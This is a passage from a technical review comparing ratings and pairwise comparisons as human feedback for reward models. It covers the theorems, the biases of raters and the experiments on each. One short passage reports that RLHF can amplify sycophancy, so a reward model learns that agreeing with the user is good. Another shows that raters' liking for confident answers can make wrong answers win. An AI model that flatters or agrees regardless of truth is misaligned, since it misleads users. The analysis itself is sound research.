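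Another problem is one of their technical conditions, which consists of two inequalities that limit how unevenly the scale may bend. The squared scale violates one of them, although the paper lists it as a valid example. Together, the inequalities keep the slope of the scale above some positive number everywhere, so any scale that satisfies them slows learning only by a constant factor, and the rate stays at $n^{-1/2}$.

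The condition also excludes a scale that is flat at the top, which would matter more for a good chatbot. If labelers give almost full marks to every decent answer, so that the average rating is $1-(1-r)^2$, answers worth 0.9 and 1 get average ratings of 0.99 and 1. Separating the two best answers is then as hard for the learner as separating the two worst ones in the table.

### The bound for undistorted comparisons

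Theorem 4 covers comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. Ji and colleagues adapt it from Zhu, Jiao and Jordan. The loss of pessimistic maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

$$C^\dagger R\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{SA + \log(1/\delta)}{n}} + SA\sqrt{\frac{\log(n/\delta)}{n}}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{\gamma} \approx e^{R\sqrt{SA}}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $C^\dagger$ measures how well the dataset covers the best policy. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, the faster of the two rates, but from a very high starting point. With ten prompts, ten possible answers to each and rewards between 0 and 1, $1/\gamma$ is about 22,000. At 10,000 comparisons and $\delta = 0.1$, the first term in the brackets is about 2,200, which guarantees nothing when no policy can lose more than 1. It would take about 5 trillion comparisons to bring that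 term down to 0.1.

Much of this constant looks avoidable. The exponent is 10 because the underlying theorem uses the Euclidean length of the whole list of 100 rewards. The proof only needs the largest gap between two answers, which is at most 2 for any candidate reward function. With 2 in the exponent, $1/\gamma$ would be 9.5. The second term would still be about 3.4 at 10,000 comparisons, so the bound would still be uninformative.

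Ji and colleagues contrast this theorem with the failure of LCB, but the theorem doesn't guarantee success in the same situation either. If the number of answers is the square of the number of judgements, its bound grows with more data instead of shrinking. They also describe the coverage condition as similar to partial coverage, but it is stronger, because $C^\dagger$ is finite only if chains of comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, including the poor ones.

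### The same distortion in both kinds of judgement

So far only the ratings were distorted. Ji and colleagues then put the same distortion into the comparisons, as if the rater first bent the scale and then compared:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar h(r(A)) - \bar h(r(B)))}}$$

In this example, two answers have true rewards of 0 and 0.1, and their ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows how many judgements are enough to pick the better answer with 95% confidence, according to a standard bound.

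| | No distortion | Squared scale |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, both answers together | 600 | 60,000 |
| Comparisons | 2,400 | 240,000 |

Undistorted comparisons need 2,400 judgements, compared with 60,000 for distorted ratings. But within each column, where both methods use the same scale, ratings need a quarter as many judgements as comparisons. The squared scale shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 for both methods, so both need a hundred times as many judgements.

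Theorem 5 expresses this as the ratio of ratings needed to comparisons needed. For any two answers with average ratings between 0 and 1, the ratio is supposed to be less than $0.25\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the ratings. Ratings would then need fewer samples than comparisons whenever the standard deviation of the noise is below 2, which is twice the length of the scale.

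The constant is wrong. The theorem refers to the total number of ratings, but the proof counts only the ratings of one answer. Another step makes ratings look four times as efficient as they are. The proof's final formula also approaches $\sigma^2/16$ for small gaps, not $\sigma^2/4$.

If $n$ ratings are split evenly between two nearly equal answers, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With $n$ comparisons of the same answers, the estimated gap has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$. The ratio of the variances is $\sigma^2$, so the two methods are equally precise when $\sigma = 1$. Ratings between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so on that scale ratings are more precise than comparisons.

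Ratings do better partly because, with rewards between 0 and 1, no answer beats another more than 73% of the time. If raters are more consistent, so that the best answer beats the worst 99.3% of the time, comparisons need fewer judgements than ratings for small gaps once the ratings' standard deviation exceeds 0.2. Which is harder to learn from depends on how accurately people rate and compare, which only experiments can measure.

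We can also give both methods the same noise by imagining a labeler who scores two answers but reports only which score is higher. If the noise is normally distributed and the gap between the answers is small, the comparison keeps $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the information that the two scores contain about the gap. The data processing argument is correct for this labeler, but the loss is modest, and the developer could make up for it with about 57% more pairs.

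Ji and colleagues conclude that the advantage of comparisons comes largely from assuming they are less biased than ratings. They find this assumption reasonable because training on comparisons has worked so well in practice, but their proof does not establish it. Comparisons may also have succeeded because they are easier to collect, or because the training methods built around them are good.

### Which biases cancel

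The theorems allow only one kind of bias, so it helps to go through the other kinds separately. The table assumes that the same person judges both answers in a comparison.

| Rater's habit | Effect on average ratings | Effect on rewards fitted to comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Scores everything a point too low | Unfair to answers this rater happened to score | None |
| Stretches or bends the scale | Distances change, order stays | Each pair keeps its order, but distances can change |
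| Likes long or confident answers | Raises their scores | Raises their rewards |
| Favours the answer on the left | None if answers appear singly | Weakens the signal if the order is random |

If a rater is equally harsh on every answer, the harshness cancels out in comparisons because they depend only on differences in reward. Developers who collect ratings can also remove much of this bias by subtracting each rater's average score, but they need enough ratings from each person and a similar mix of answers for everyone.

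Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them only partly removes the effect of a stretched scale. A labeler who scores two answers 2 and 6 and one who scores them 3 and 5 may both choose the same answer. But reward models also learn from how consistently raters choose, and people who see a larger difference may choose more consistently. In Ji and colleagues' model of distorted comparisons they do, so the distortion remains in the win rates.

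Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the Bradley-Terry model adds raters' liking for length or a confident tone to the reward, so the bias does not cancel out. Suppose a cautious, correct answer has a true reward of 2 and a confident, wrong one has a true reward of 1, but raters' liking for confidence adds 1.5 to the wrong answer's fitted reward. The fitted rewards are then 2 and 2.5, and the wrong answer wins 62% of the time. The model fits these choices perfectly, so testing it on more comparisons from the same raters would not reveal the error.

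Agreement with the user works the same way. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a reward model can learn that "agreement is good" even if the dataset contains prompts from both sides of an issue. Balancing the prompts removes, for example, a preference for one political opinion, but raters can still reward the answer that agrees with the user.

### Pooling careful and careless raters

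Raters may share the same idea of a good answer and still differ in how reliably they recognise one. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a common model of this, which multiplies the reward gap by a number $\beta$ for each rater:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A high $\beta$ means that the rater's choices follow the rewards closely, and at $\beta = 0$ the rater chooses at random. If everyone has the same $\beta$, only the unit of reward changes. If a developer pools raters with different values, the fitted scale bends. Suppose half of the comparisons come from careless raters with $\beta = 0.5$ and half from careful ones with $\beta = 3$:

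| True gap | Careless raters choose the better answer | Careful raters choose it | Pooled | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 79% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 73% | 99.8% | 86% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 88% | nearly 100% | 94% | 2.76 |

The true gap quadruples from the first row to the last, but the fitted gap only about doubles. The order is still correct here because everyone judged the same pairs. It can be wrong if careful raters judge some pairs and careless raters judge others, because the same true gap then produces a larger fitted gap on the pairs that careful raters judged.

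Developers can estimate a separate $\beta$ for each rater if the dataset records who made each choice. But Liu, Shi and Sun point out that one number per person may be too simple, because a rater's reliability can vary with the type of prompt. They describe newer methods that account for this or choose which rater to ask about each pair. Raters may also want different things, in which case a developer first has to decide whose reward the model should learn.

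### Errors that are hard to notice

Xing extends the idea of reliability from raters to pairs of answers. A comparison can be close to 50–50 because the answers are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that raters rarely notice. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking in which every majority is right. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. C gives a wrong figure. Raters easily notice it beside B, which has the same layout, but often miss it beside A, which has a different one. With numbers from Xing's example and 100 comparisons of each pair, the results are roughly these:

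| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 88 | 128 |
| C | 40 | 12 | – | 52 |

A beats both B and C, but B has the most wins, so the fitted model ranks B first. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this ranking. Ratings avoid this reversal because C gets one average score rather than a different result against each opponent. However, a rater who sees C alone may still miss the wrong figure.

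Low attention also increases the number of comparisons needed, even when it does no other harm. Xing proves that the number needed to tell which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so raters who are half as attentive to a difference must make four times as many comparisons. No estimation method can avoid this. If the learner doesn't know how attentive raters were, the comparisons alone can't show whether a weak preference reflects a small difference or a larger one that raters paid little attention to.

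Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. If one score per model explained all the votes, any cycles would be due to chance. Cyclic patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. An excess this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where mistakes may be harder to see.

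This is weak evidence for the attention theory, because the votes mix different prompts and voters, which can produce cycles by itself. The damage to the overall ranking of models seems limited, since a single score per model explains nearly all of the variation. But voters can all miss the same errors without producing any cycles, so we can't learn much from the test about how common that is.

### When raters change together

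A rater's standards can also change during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider labelers who work long hours or read distressing material and begin to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. Comparisons would remove the effect of fatigue if it only made people harsher, but they don't remove a change in what people want from an answer.

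Suppose 20% of comparisons come from labelers in this state, who become 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. A supportive answer that would otherwise win half the time now wins 53% of the time, which adds 0.12 to its fitted reward. Training with the KL penalty used for chatbots then multiplies the final model's odds of giving this answer rather than the other by $e^{0.12\eta}$. If the penalty is weak, with $\eta = 10$, the odds more than triple. Hiring more labelers under the same conditions does not reduce the shift.

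Labelers who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent labelers. If 1,000 labelers work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent labelers. This loss of precision is a separate problem from bias, because labelers who work independently can still share a bias, and labelers whose errors are correlated may have no bias on average.

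These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, and most of their evidence about working conditions comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers. They suggest checking whether preferences drift over a working session or as the share of distressing prompts rises. Companies that keep timestamps and rater identities could check this with existing data.

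### Near-certain preferences and wrong labels

Comparisons have another weakness, even when raters are unbiased. When one answer nearly always wins, a tiny change in its win rate means a large change in its fitted reward. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study how this affects predictions for pairs that raters never compared.

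Suppose A beats a weak answer C in 99% of comparisons, and B beats C in 98%. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. Now suppose two training runs produce models that put A's win rate against C at 99.99% and 98.01%, while both keep B's at 98%. The first model predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper gives about 96% for the first model, but its own formula gives 99.5%.) The models differ by about 2 percentage points on a training pair but by about 50 on the new pair.

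Xu and Kankanhalli also tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they trained with DPO on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of their comparisons, and the second beat a third in a share that they varied from 0 to 100%. The training data never compared the first and third. Small changes in how often the second beat the third could take the model from almost never preferring the first to the third to almost always preferring it. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory did not predict them, so the logistic curve is probably not the only cause.

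Wrong labels have a similar effect. If raters click the wrong answer 1% of the time, no answer can appear to win more than 99% of its comparisons, so no directly measured gap can exceed 4.6:

| True gap | True win rate | Win rate with 1% misclicks | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.0% | 4.6 |

Small gaps hardly change, while the largest shrinks by more than half. Average ratings are less fragile in this respect. If a labeler enters a wrong number on a 1-to-7 form 1% of the time, the average moves by at most 0.06 points, however good or bad the answer is.

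Developers can limit the damage by treating extreme win rates as less extreme, but Xu and Kankanhalli note that the model then understates strong preferences. They suggest that this is a poor choice for a model that only has to suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow field, and a better one for a general-purpose model that will meet many unfamiliar pairs. They also recommend rankings of three or more answers, having proved that the probability of a whole ranking is less sensitive to changes in other probabilities. This is partly because any one complete ranking is less likely to begin with, so the result does not show that the fitted rewards are more stable.

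## Experiments on how accurately people rate and compare

Shah and colleagues measured how accurately people rate and compare in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned the 100 workers in each experiment to either score items or compare them in pairs, and paid each worker 20 cents. In one experiment, some workers estimated the ages of ten people from photographs, while others saw the photographs in pairs and picked the older person.

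### Seven tasks, scored or compared

To measure both groups' errors in the same way, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons. If a worker guessed 34 for one person and 41 for the next, this counted as picking the second person. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and image search results have no correct answer, so the "error" in those two tasks is how often the workers' judgements disagreed. The times are medians for the whole task. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by the same group, gives different values for some entries, which the table shows in brackets.

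| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% (17%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% (20%) | 84 s | 305 s (144 s) |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% (42%) | 144 s (316 s) | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% (29%) | 66 s | 134 s |
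| Quality of product taglines | 29% (44%) | 31% (42%) | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 22% (31%) | 27% (35%) | 105 s | 185 s |

In the original figures, the workers who compared made fewer errors and finished sooner in all seven tasks.

These results refute the data processing argument as a claim about people. If people compared two photographs by estimating both ages and picking the higher estimate, the two error columns should be about the same. Since direct comparisons were more accurate, people probably use information that their scores don't reflect, such as which of two faces has more wrinkles.

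Some psychologists think that people score items by comparing them. *The ordinal nature of emotions* (2017) describes a theory in which people have no inner scale of value. They compare an item with a few others they remember, especially recent ones, and value it by its rank among them. A rating of 5 early in a session may then mean something different from a 5 an hour later, because the rater has new examples in mind.

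The revised figures weaken the evidence from Mechanical Turk. The largest difference in error between scoring and comparing, for city distances, shrinks from 29 percentage points to 3, and scoring becomes slightly more accurate for taglines. The later paper doesn't mention the changes when it discusses the table. One change looks like a misplaced entry, since the 144 seconds listed for comparing spelling in 2014 is listed for scoring distances in 2015.

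Chance could easily explain the smaller differences. The distance task had 16 items, so if about 50 workers each judged eight pairs, a difference of 3 points is about one standard error. Chance is less likely to explain the differences of 11 points for circles and 9 for piano notes. Those two tasks depend on seeing which circle is larger or hearing which note is higher. Judging a tagline is closer to judging a chatbot's answer, and in the revised figures, comparing taglines was no more accurate than rating them.

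All seven tasks were also short and simple, and nobody trained a reward model or a policy on the judgements. The experiments measure the noise in raw answers, which is only part of what determines how well a system learns.

### Estimates from five workers

Shah and colleagues also used the answers to estimate the true values in the three tasks where this was possible. In each of 100 repetitions, they picked five workers who had scored items and five who had compared them, and fitted a standard model to each group's answers. They rescaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1 and measured the average squared error. They also computed Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

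| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, scores | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better order in every task. They also gave smaller squared errors for distances and piano notes, although a comparison doesn't include any magnitude. For spelling, the squared errors were nearly equal. Each group had five workers, but the workers who compared were faster, so comparisons did better per minute than the table suggests.

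The distance task gave the strongest fitted result in favour of comparisons, but that result is doubtful. A worker who gets 20% of pairs wrong has a tau of about 0.6, and an average over five such workers should normally do better, yet the scores produced a tau of 0.085. That is close to the 0.08 expected from an error rate of 46%. The 2015 paper changed the raw figures for this task the most, revising the error rate to 20%, but repeated the fitted results unchanged. The low tau may not be a mistake, since one worker with wildly large guesses can spoil an average of five.

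### The break-even level of noise

Shah and colleagues also proved how accurate the best possible estimates can be. Their ratings are unbiased and have normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For comparisons they use the Thurstone model, which has a normal curve in place of the logistic one. A person perceives the gap between two items with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma_o$ and reports only which item seems better. With $n$ judgements spread evenly over $d$ items, the worst-case squared error per item is

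$$\text{ratings: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa$ is at most 0.25 and falls towards zero if the items can differ by much more than the noise.

Both errors halve when the number of judgements doubles and double when the number of items doubles. So whichever method is more accurate stays more accurate as a project grows, and the choice between them depends on the noise and the spread of true values. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* extends this conclusion to a wider class of models that includes Bradley-Terry.

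The theorem doesn't show where the break-even point is. Even with $\kappa$ at 0.25, comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the ratings' noise, and ratings are guaranteed to be better only if comparisons are more than 70 times as noisy. Almost any real case falls between these two limits. The 2015 paper also leaves the exact boundary open.

Suppose a learner uses labelers' judgments to estimate the gap in quality between two nearly equally good explanations of why the sky is blue. With $n$ ratings split evenly between the two, the estimated gap has a variance of $4\sigma_c^2/n$. If $n$ labelers each compare the two instead, the variance is $\pi\sigma_o^2/(2n)$.

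If each labeler compares by forming two private scores and subtracting them, the noise variances of the two scores add, so $\sigma_o = \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$ and the variance for comparisons becomes $\pi\sigma_c^2/n$. The variance for ratings, $4\sigma_c^2/n$, is 1.27 times as large, so one comparison is worth 1.27 ratings. If the noise in ratings has a standard deviation of one point and the target standard error is 0.1 points, the learner needs 400 ratings or 314 comparisons.

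However, labelers must read 628 explanations to make the comparisons and only 400 to give the ratings. Comparisons therefore supply 64% as much information as ratings per explanation read, the same figure as in the earlier example of a labeler who reports only which of two scores is higher.

Real people may compare more accurately than this. In the journal version of the 2015 paper, Shah et al. infer from their experiments that a direct comparison is less noisy than the difference between two scores. Whether this is enough depends on the unit of cost:

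| Unit of cost | Comparisons are better if $\sigma_o$ is below |
|---|---|
| Judgements | $1.60\,\sigma_c$ |
| Items viewed | $1.13\,\sigma_c$ |

Subtracting two private scores gives noise of $1.41\,\sigma_c$, which lies between the two limits. To match scoring per item viewed, a direct comparison has to be 20% less noisy than the subtraction. We can roughly estimate whether Mechanical Turk workers achieved this by assuming that all pairs in a task had the same true gap. An error rate of 17% then means that the gap is 0.95 times the noise, and an error rate of 6% means that it is 1.55 times the noise. On the revised figures, comparing was about 39% less noisy than subtracting for circles and 34% for piano notes, but only 15% for ages and 12% for distances. These percentages probably overstate the advantage of comparing, because the scoring errors include ties.

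### More than two items

The advantage of 1.27 per judgement holds only when there are two items. With ten nearly equal explanations, a rating of one explanation helps to measure its gap to all nine others, while a comparison directly measures a single gap. If the labelers compare all pairs equally often, the same calculation gives a value of

$$\frac{2d}{\pi(d-1)} \text{ ratings per comparison}$$

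for $d$ items. This is 1.27 for two items, 0.95 for three and 0.71 for ten. Per explanation read, the value for ten items is only 0.35. So a learner that has to measure many items needs direct comparisons to be considerably less noisy than subtracted scores before they pay off.

With comparisons, unlike ratings, someone must also choose which pairs to show. Suppose the ten explanations form a chain, and labelers compare each one only with the next. To estimate the gap between the first and the last, the learner has to add up nine estimates along with their errors. For the same accuracy, this takes nine times as many comparisons as spreading them over all pairs. Comparing every explanation with one fixed reference, as the Preference-to-Reward interface does, takes only twice as many as using all pairs if neither explanation is the reference. As an earlier example showed, a chain is still useful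 when the first and last items are very far apart.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* tests how the choice of pairs affects estimates, using 140 Mechanical Turk workers for each of the circle, age and distance tasks. Workers were randomly assigned to one of five patterns of pairs. The estimates were generally best when the pattern included all pairs and worst when it was a chain, as the theory predicts.

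### Judgements, items viewed and minutes

Mechanical Turk workers finished the comparison form faster than the age-estimate form, which matters to a developer who pays labelers by the hour, but the two forms may have contained different numbers of judgements. If every photograph appeared once on each form, a worker made ten age estimates in 70 seconds or five comparisons in 31 seconds. That is about 7 seconds per estimate and 6 per comparison, so most of the time saved would have come from making fewer judgements.

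Across the seven tasks, with the revised times, comparing took 44% to 73% as long as scoring, and typically 57%. Suppose again that people compare by subtracting private scores and that both forms show the same items. If the learner needs only the gap between two nearly equal items, comparisons supply 64% as much information as scores in 57% of the time, or about 12% more per minute. If it needs all the gaps among ten items, comparisons supply 35% as much information in 57% of the time, or about 38% less per minute. If comparisons are a third less noisy than the subtraction assumption implies, as they seemed to be for piano notes, they supply more information per minute than scores in both cases.

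Most of the time spent judging long texts presumably goes into reading. Comparing two essays may take nearly twice as long as rating one, so the time needed is roughly proportional to the number of texts read. Once someone has read both essays, giving an additional number takes little extra work, as Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported when they added payment amounts to their comparisons. Collecting ratings and comparisons from the same reading may therefore take less time than collecting them separately.

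Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, directly measured how many minutes the judgments took. They took 100 news articles, each with one reference summary and four written by software, and had people judge how coherent and how repetitive the summaries were. Some annotators rated each summary from 1 to 7. Others ranked all five summaries of an article from best to worst, without ties. Sixty annotators took part in each version, and three of them judged each summary.

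Annotators agreed more about coherence when they ranked than when they rated. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.43 for rankings and 0.22 for ratings. Rankings also gave more reliable system scores for the same amount of annotator time.

For repetition, annotators instead agreed more when rating summaries (alpha of 0.27) than when ranking them (0.18). Most summaries contained no repetition, and most ratings were a 7. Annotators who had to rank five equally good summaries probably chose an arbitrary order, and some complained that the task was difficult. When rating, they could give every summary the same score. Ranking was also less efficient per minute at first, but it caught up as annotators did more work, because it took less time overall.

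The disagreements mattered less once Steen and Markert averaged over many annotators. They repeatedly split the judgements into two halves with different annotators and articles, and the system scores from the two halves correlated at 0.91 or higher for both formats and both qualities. A developer who wants to know which of five systems is best could use either format. Training a reward model is more demanding because it uses judgements of individual answers, and agreement on those was low throughout. Steen and Markert also found that collecting one judgement each on many summaries is better than collecting several on fewer when comparing systems on a fixed budget.

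### Numbers given side by side

People can also score several items while looking at them together. Most experiments change both whether raters see the alternatives and whether they give a number, and this method separates the two. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2018), in *RankME*, tested it on sentences from three systems that turn structured data into text, with judgements from three crowd workers for each of 100 outputs per system.

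In one version, workers rated each sentence on a six-point scale. In another, called magnitude estimation, they scored each sentence relative to a reference sentence with a fixed score, so a sentence that seemed twice as good as the reference got twice its score. RankME used the same kind of score but asked workers to judge the outputs of all three systems relative to one another. The table shows agreement as an intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if most of the variation in scores comes from the sentences and near 0 if most of it comes from differences between raters and from noise.

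| Quality judged | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Judging the sentences together improved agreement most for naturalness. For informativeness, the ordinary scale worked about as well, perhaps because workers could check each sentence against the data it was supposed to express.

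These figures come from separate tasks for each quality. When workers judged all three qualities in one task, agreement on overall quality fell to 0.02 with the six-point scale and 0.10 with RankME. For informativeness, the six-point scale had the highest agreement in the combined task, at 0.93 against 0.72. How the task is organised can therefore matter more than whether workers rate or compare.

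RankME keeps numerical scores, so its success is better evidence for showing raters the alternatives together than for discarding the scores. However, the numbers were not needed to rank the three systems, since Novikova and colleagues obtained the same ranking after reducing the scores to wins, losses and ties.

Best-worst scaling asks people to pick only the highest and lowest of several items. *Baby Bear* (2024), a paper on rating scales, cites a 2017 study by Kiritchenko and Mohammad in which this method produced more accurate and reliable scores than direct ratings for how positive or negative words and phrases are.

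### Emotion and experience

Researchers who study emotions have made some of the strongest arguments against ratings. In *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), Yannakakis and Martínez review research on how people report feelings, preferences and their experience of using software. They argue that different people use rating scales differently and that the steps on a scale may be unequal. They consider most analyses of ratings invalid because averaging treats the labels as if they were measurements.

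Yannakakis and Hallam compared ratings with rankings in two datasets. In both, the ratings were less consistent and depended more on the order in which participants experienced the options. Every participant gave both ratings and rankings, so differences between groups of people cannot explain these results.

When only ratings are available, Yannakakis and Martínez recommend converting each person's ratings to rankings. This discards the sizes of the gaps between ratings, but they think little is lost because those sizes have no fixed meaning. They also cite one analysis in which treating ratings as numbers gave much the same correlations as treating them as ranks. Their review presents no new experiment, and its argument is strongest for ratings of feelings, which nobody can check against a correct answer.

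### Written and spoken chatbot answers

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, collected both ratings and comparisons from the same people in a setting much closer to chatbot training. They chose 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two possible answers. Some participants read the answers and others heard them in synthesised speech. Each participant rated the two answers on a slider from 1 to 100 that showed no numbers, then chose one or declared a tie.

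People agreed about as much when rating written answers on a slider as when choosing between them (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23 for the slider and 0.22 for the choices). For spoken answers, they agreed more on the slider (0.32, against 0.16 for the choices). But the two formats measure agreement about different things. If everyone rates both answers to one prompt low and both answers to another high, alpha for the slider can be high even if people disagree about which answer in each pair is better. The choices measure only agreement about which answer in a pair is better, which is the kind a learner needs to pick the best answer to a prompt.

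A choice between two answers can also reflect very different gaps in slider ratings. When participants picked a winner, their slider ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 42 points for written answers (median 34) and 28 points for spoken ones (median 20). If a developer turned these ratings into comparisons and treated every gap below 25 points as a tie, more than half of the preferences for spoken answers would be lost, but fewer than half of those for written answers.

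Participants gave higher ratings to whichever answer came second, in speech and in text. Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting ratings for audio, partly because they think nobody can correct a choice for this effect afterwards. But if the dataset records the order, a Bradley-Terry model can correct for the average effect over many comparisons by including a bonus for the second answer, just as sports models include one for the home team. This correction can't show which individual choices the order changed.

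The time each trial took is a better argument for keeping the ratings. Trials averaged 136 seconds with two spoken answers and 79 seconds with two written ones, including the listening or reading, two ratings and a choice. Asking only which answer was better would save a developer little of that time.

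## Experiments with simulated robots and game agents

How well an agent learns depends on both the accuracy of the judgements and the way its reward model uses them. Researchers can test the two together by training some agents on ratings and others on comparisons, then measuring how much programmed reward the agents earn.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method that most of these studies build on. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model fitted to their choices then supplied a reward for every step. Simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the programmed reward. For Atari games, the contractors made 5,500 comparisons, and the results varied from game to game.

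The same paper contains an early test of comparisons against scores. For the scores, software computed the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that total, using squared error, instead of predicting which of two clips had the higher total. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better on Atari.

By the data processing inequality, the best possible learner could not have done worse with the exact totals than with the comparisons, but a learner that minimises squared error on badly scaled numbers can. Christiano and colleagues think the scale of the rewards, which varies a lot in the robot tasks, caused the problem. Under squared error, predicting 900 for a clip worth 1,000 gives a penalty of 10,000, while predicting 5 for a clip worth 10 gives a penalty of only 25, so training concentrates on the large numbers.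 In the Atari games, they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, which avoids this problem.

Simulated comparisons worked even though they contained no errors, because the reward of a clip is a sum over many steps. If a clip with three fast strides and one stumble beats a clip of a robot standing still, the reward for three strides must be larger than the penalty for a stumble. Enough choices of this kind determine the relative sizes of the rewards. Error-free choices between single answers can't reveal how much better one answer is.

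### Rating classes with fitted boundaries

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different loss for ratings. A rater watches one clip and puts it in one of several classes, such as bad, ok and good. The reward model predicts the total reward of every rated clip, and the software rescales these predictions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

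The software then sets the boundaries between classes. Suppose a rater calls 20 clips bad, 50 ok and 30 good. The software sorts the 100 predictions and puts the first boundary halfway between the 20th and 21st, and the second halfway between the 70th and 71st. If a harsher rater calls 60 clips bad, the first boundary is higher, so the harshness does no harm as long as one person rates all the clips.

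If $\tilde R$ is the rescaled prediction for a clip, and $b_i$ and $b_{i+1}$ are the boundaries of class $i$, the modelled probability that the rater chooses this class is

$$Q(i) = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde R - b_i)(\tilde R - b_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde R - b_j)(\tilde R - b_{j+1})}}$$

where a larger $k$ means a more consistent rater. With five classes of equal width, $k = 30$ and a prediction of 0.5, the middle class has a probability of 62%, its two neighbours 19% each and the two extreme classes 0.5% each. The loss is $-\log Q$ of the class that the rater chose. It is 0.48 if the rater chose the middle class and 5.3 if the rater chose the top one, in which case training raises the prediction.

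White and colleagues first compared ratings with preferences using simulated raters on two walking robots, with 1,000 queries for Walker and 2,000 for Quadruped. Each query was either one clip to rate or one pair of clips to compare. On Walker, ratings worked better with more rating classes, and ratings with five or six classes beat comparisons. On Quadruped, ratings worked worse with more classes, but ratings with two or three classes beat comparisons. White and colleagues suspect that their simulated rater drew the class boundaries badly on Quadruped, because it divided the largest possible range of rewards into equal parts.

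A two-class rating carries at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison. The usual argument for ratings, that a finer scale provides more information, therefore can't explain why two-class ratings succeeded on Quadruped.

One author also rated clips of a third robot, Cheetah, using two to eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The test had only three runs for each number of classes, but the result is plausible because eight levels of quality are hard to tell apart in clips of a second or two.

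### Half an hour of rating or comparing

White and colleagues then recruited 20 people with no experience of these tasks. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a robot called Swimmer to swim, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order.

Agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, or better. On Cheetah the two methods were similar, partly because one run with ratings failed badly. When White and colleagues plotted results from only the three best participants for each task, agents trained on ratings did better on both Cheetah and Swimmer. This is weak evidence, because they picked the participants after seeing the results. Hopper learned to backflip with both methods, and White and colleagues thought the best backflip learned from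 ratings looked more like a proper one.

Participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute. In half an hour, that is about 420 ratings, or 260 comparisons covering about 520 clips. Both methods got the same amount of human time, so there was no need to choose between counting judgements and counting items viewed.

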